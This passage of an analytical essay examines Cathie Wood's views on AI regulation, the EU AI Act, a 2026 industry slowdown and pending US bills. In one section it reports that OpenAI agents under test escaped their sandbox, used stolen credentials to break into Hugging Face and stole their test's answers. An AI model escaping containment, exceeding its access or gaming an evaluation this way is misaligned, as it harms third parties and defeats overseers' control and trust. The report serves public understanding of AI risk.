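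Other people made the comparison in support of Wood's position. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". The Spectator's *Vance shows why America is leaving Europe in the dust on AI* applauded the line. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, came closer to Wood's argument about timing, as he thought the Act was arriving before Europe had a strong AI market, according to Lib Dem Voice's *To foster AI and technology innovation, words alone are not enough*.

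### Do European rules slow innovation?

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and sets detailed rules for "high-risk" ones, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan. Companies that build high-risk systems must manage the systems' risks, document how they work and make sure that people can oversee them. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties. The strictest apply to models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the Biden order's main threshold, because the law presumes that these models are especially risky.

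The best argument against the Act is that uncertainty deters investment. In Stanford HAI's *Europe's Innovation Pivot*, the economist Susan Athey said that if investors can't tell whether a product will count as high-risk, "they won't invest". Companies can therefore lose investment before the Act's duties apply, including companies that might turn out to be exempt.

The GDPR, the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018, also provides evidence. The economist Joel Waldfogel and three colleagues studied apps in Google's store and found that the law drove out about a third of them and that launches of new apps fell by half. The GDPR covers almost any app that handles personal data, while the AI Act's heaviest duties apply only to listed uses, so the Act may have a smaller effect. But the study makes it hard to believe that European digital rules have no economic downside.

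Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, gave the best-known reply in a 2024 article, "The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation". She attributed Europe's lag to factors other than digital regulation: a market still split by language and national law, start-ups that struggle to raise capital, bankruptcy laws that punish failure, and fewer talented immigrants than the United States attracts. The timing helps her case, since Google, Amazon and Facebook were dominant before the GDPR existed, and Europe was behind in foundation models before the AI Act became law in 2024.

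Bradford and Waldfogel can both be right, because repealing the Act would not give Europe deep capital markets, but the Act could still stop some start-ups at the margin. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) concluded that Europe needs an ambitious industrial policy alongside its rules. European officials also claim the advantage of uniform rules, which Trump was trying to create by executive order. In Axios' *Inside Europe's AI playbook* (2026), EU commissioner Magnus Brunner defended the Act as "guardrails" that build trust and contrasted it with America's state-by-state approach.

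Even so, the EU has partly accepted that its rules came too early. Most high-risk duties were due in August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, The National Law Review reported that month. This gives a start-up that screens job applications, for example, more time to prepare. The delay did not cover general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect those models, restrict their sale and fine developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web.

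## 2026: her response when AI companies called for a slowdown

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents found a previously unknown flaw that let them escape their test environment and reach the open internet. They then used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems and steal the answers to their test. METR, an independent evaluator that investigated in August, thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Hugging Face detected and contained the break-in on its own, days before OpenAI linked the incident to its testing.

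Sam Altman said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Semafor reported that OpenAI and Anthropic backed a petition in which 1,224 AI workers called for regulation to slow the most advanced work. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would gain if all cooperated, but each does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do. Laboratories that want to slow down together therefore have to trust one another or have someone check that they all do so.

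Calls for a slowdown increased in September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the industry understood the risks but was moving ahead anyway, according to PBS News' *AI researcher warns companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026). That weekend Dario Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". Wheatley (2026) reported in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei's two main rivals supported him. According to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on Saturday 12 September.

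### What Wood said about the slowdown

Wood responded within days. 信報財經新聞 reported her remarks in Chinese, and no English original is readily available. She called the leaders' commitment to slow down a positive step that would help safeguard the industry's development, and she thought close scrutiny of AI's direction was also good for the industry. She said that understanding a problem was half of solving it, and that, having lived through the technology and telecoms bubble and crash, she was glad industry leaders were warning of AI's risks.

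She was much more critical of two Anthropic researchers who had warned the week before that the risk of AI killing people was rising. She called their warning absurd, but said it was an excellent opportunity to get the whole world to focus on cybersecurity in AI.

Wood often compares the AI boom with the dot-com bubble. Early in 2026 she said the market was "much healthier" than it had been during the bubble, Oninvest reported. On a panel in May, she blamed the dot-com crash on technologies that were not ready and cost too much (Milken Institute, 2026). In September she implied another difference, that the leaders of the 1990s boom had not given warnings like those from AI companies.

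That is mostly fair, but at least one of them did. In September 1999 Steve Ballmer, then president of Microsoft, called the overvaluation of technology shares absurd. The Nasdaq index fell that day, then rose more than 80% to its peak the following March.

The comparison also mixes two kinds of risk. Investors lost money after 2000 because companies had borrowed to build far more than customers would pay for. Coxon was worried about AI that people can't control. An AI company with a sensible share price could still lose control of a model, and being frank about that danger wouldn't prevent a company from being overvalued.

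Understanding the risks also seems to be less than half of the solution. Coxon complained that the companies already understood them and carried on; they lacked a way to stop together.

### Her view of the extinction warnings

Coxon was presumably one of the two researchers Wood had in mind. The other may have been Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger put the risk of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026).

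Hubinger would agree with Wood if she meant that the models of September 2026 were not about to kill everyone. A claim about the next ten years would need an argument, and the newspaper reports none. She can't easily argue that AI will stay too weak to be dangerous, because she thinks a "technology revolution" could raise average real economic growth above 7% by the end of the decade, according to Bloomberg's *Ark Invest CEO and CIO Cathie Wood Talks Tech, Tesla and Deregulation*. She would have to argue that people will keep control of very capable systems.

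Her interest in cybersecurity could be the start of that case. Hugging Face did stop the intruders, and better defences would also help against human criminals. Altman also called for more rigorous security that week, according to *Anthropic CEO renews call for AI slowdown as Nvidia's urges acceleration* (Abril, 2026). But the intruders in July were OpenAI's own agents, which had escaped the environment meant to contain them. The incident was both a cybersecurity failure and a small example of what the researchers fear, so it gives little reason to take the first problem seriously and call the second absurd.

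Other critics went further than Wood. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, called the warnings science fiction and a publicity wave meant to shape regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). 信報財經新聞 reported that President Trump called the talk of danger a hoax and suggested that politicians or China might be behind it. He accused Amodei of pretending to be an angel. He also said the only control AI needed was a strong president, and that the United States could already regulate and prosecute AI companies. Wood shared Trump's contempt for the worst predictions, but she praised the executives for speaking up, while Trump attacked Amodei for doing so.

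Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, objected to the slowdown itself. "Run as fast as you can," he told a San Francisco conference where Amodei had repeated his call, according to a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had argued in July that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions". ARK wrote something similar about the Biden order in 2023. Wood sided with Amodei on the pace of development, although the two executives' arguments sound more like her own earlier ones.

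### Has she changed her mind?

In January 2025 Wood said it was too early for governments to regulate AI heavily. In September 2026 she was welcoming a decision by companies. A believer in free markets can hold both views with little contradiction. A company that spends longer testing its product is making its own business decision and can reverse it the next month if the delay proves pointless. A legal limit is harder to undo, and the officials who impose it do not bear the consequences of the delay.

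Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives and researchers who wanted governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint, because they did not think they could slow the race safely on their own. If Wood liked the slowdown only because it was voluntary, she was praising the part of the plan that its supporters thought would fail by itself. A voluntary agreement among the largest AI companies could also resemble a cartel, which is what economists usually call an industry's largest producers when they agree to produce less.

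Her argument that delay does harm also counts against voluntary slowdowns, so it fits the September remarks less well. She may have expected a short slowdown. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. If training costs fall 70% a year, as Wood said in 2023, losing six weeks of progress across the whole industry would leave them about 15% higher, and a delay at one company would raise them much less.

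Some evidence suggests that she has softened. In 2023 she treated Google's talk of safety as an excuse. As late as April 2026, ARK's podcast discussed whether Anthropic was withholding its Mythos model for 100 days as a marketing tactic or to give companies time to fix security flaws, according to show notes from WOLF Financial (2026). By September Wood was taking the executives at their word. But her trust in companies does not seem to extend to regulators. In *Cathie Wood*, the Morningstar interview from early 2026, she complained that American regulation strangles health care by focusing too much on safety.

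She also had money at stake, because ARK owns shares in the companies run by Amodei, Altman and Musk, whom she was praising. Fear of AI can lead investors to sell those shares. BNN Bloomberg's *Existential threats join bubble fears as AI mood sobers at Singapore forums* (2026) reported in October that investors at two conferences were concerned about existential as well as financial risks.

Wood had tried to calm markets before. In February Citrini Research published a scenario in which AI pushed unemployment to 10.2% and American shares fell 38%. The next day she replied on X that ARK expected a productivity boom and faster growth, according to Finviz. *'We're Still in the Parking Lot'* (Lange, 2026) reports that in October she denied that AI was a bubble. ARK was then buying shares in CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power for AI and whose bonds were falling to distressed levels.

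Self-interest explains her reassuring tone better than it explains her support for slowing down. A long slowdown would give rivals time to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, which would hurt ARK. A short one that calmed the public would suit ARK well. She did not say in her remarks which she wanted.

The free-market explanation needs the fewest assumptions, because she is reported to have praised only what companies had said or promised. Both it and the financial explanation could be true. The idea that she has softened towards regulation has the least support, and only her view of a binding rule could test it.

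### The November remarks

On 9 November, after a sell-off had cut the value of American shares by $3 trillion, IBTimes UK published *Cathie Wood Says AI Slowdown Could Strengthen the Boom* (2026). The slowdown in the headline was in building AI infrastructure, such as data centres, though readers could easily take it as more support for Amodei. Wood thought that constraints on this building could make companies spend with more discipline and so strengthen the industry. The article mentions political uncertainty as something that was unsettling investors and does not suggest that she welcomed it.

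Her point draws on the telecoms bubble, in which companies laid far more cable than anyone needed. A company that can't get enough electricity or equipment can't overbuild as badly. ARK also had an interest in this question, because overbuilding would push down the rents CoreWeave can charge. ARK Invest's *August 2026 mARKet Update Summary* (2026) had discussed the returns on this kind of infrastructure.

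Wood's reported reason was about spending, and her remarks are not evidence that she supports regulation of data centres or models. Governments do impose some limits on construction, as when a town refuses permission for a data centre, but an investor can see a benefit in a constraint without wanting anyone to impose it.

### The rules she would have to accept or oppose

In June 2026 Trump issued an order on voluntary review of AI models that ruled out mandatory licensing. This made federal oversight light enough on paper that someone who objects only to heavy regulation could accept it, though it may have been heavier in practice. Kahn (2026) argued that month, in *Decision on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, that the administration's treatment of the two models meant the United States already had a licensing regime and did not want to admit it.

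An unacknowledged licence may be worse for a developer than an official one, because nobody publishes the conditions for getting it. An unacknowledged licence would also worry investors. UBS's *What tighter US frontier model rules could mean for the AI trade* doubted that tighter restrictions would last, but warned that if they did, laboratories could become less willing to invest in more capable models.

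Members of Congress have proposed much more. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards.
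- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

Wood's January 2025 statement suggests she would oppose the MONITOR Act, which is close to the licensing Altman proposed in 2023. Her view of the FRONTIER Act is harder to predict, because the act sets no binding standards but includes a power to block models. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so they would not give AI the single set of national rules she wants for self-driving cars.

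The SAFE AI Act would be the most revealing test of Wood's position because it could make a slowdown a legal requirement. She would have some reason to support a power to require one if she welcomed the September calls because she thought AI was moving too fast, but she would have to oppose it if she welcomed them because companies were making their own decisions. She might find liability easier to accept than the rest of the draft, since developers could still build what they like without asking permission. They would have to pay for damage to other people, a cost that Wright's law leaves out.

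ARK's earlier worry that regulation would entrench established companies applies to all three proposals. Amodei had answered a similar charge in August, when critics accused him of seeking such regulation. Fortune (2026) quoted his reply that "it's complicated and really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". He said Anthropic tried hard to make proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies". A rule that slowed those companies and exempted everyone else would protect the small developers ARK defended in 2023, but disadvantage the large ones in which it now holds shares.
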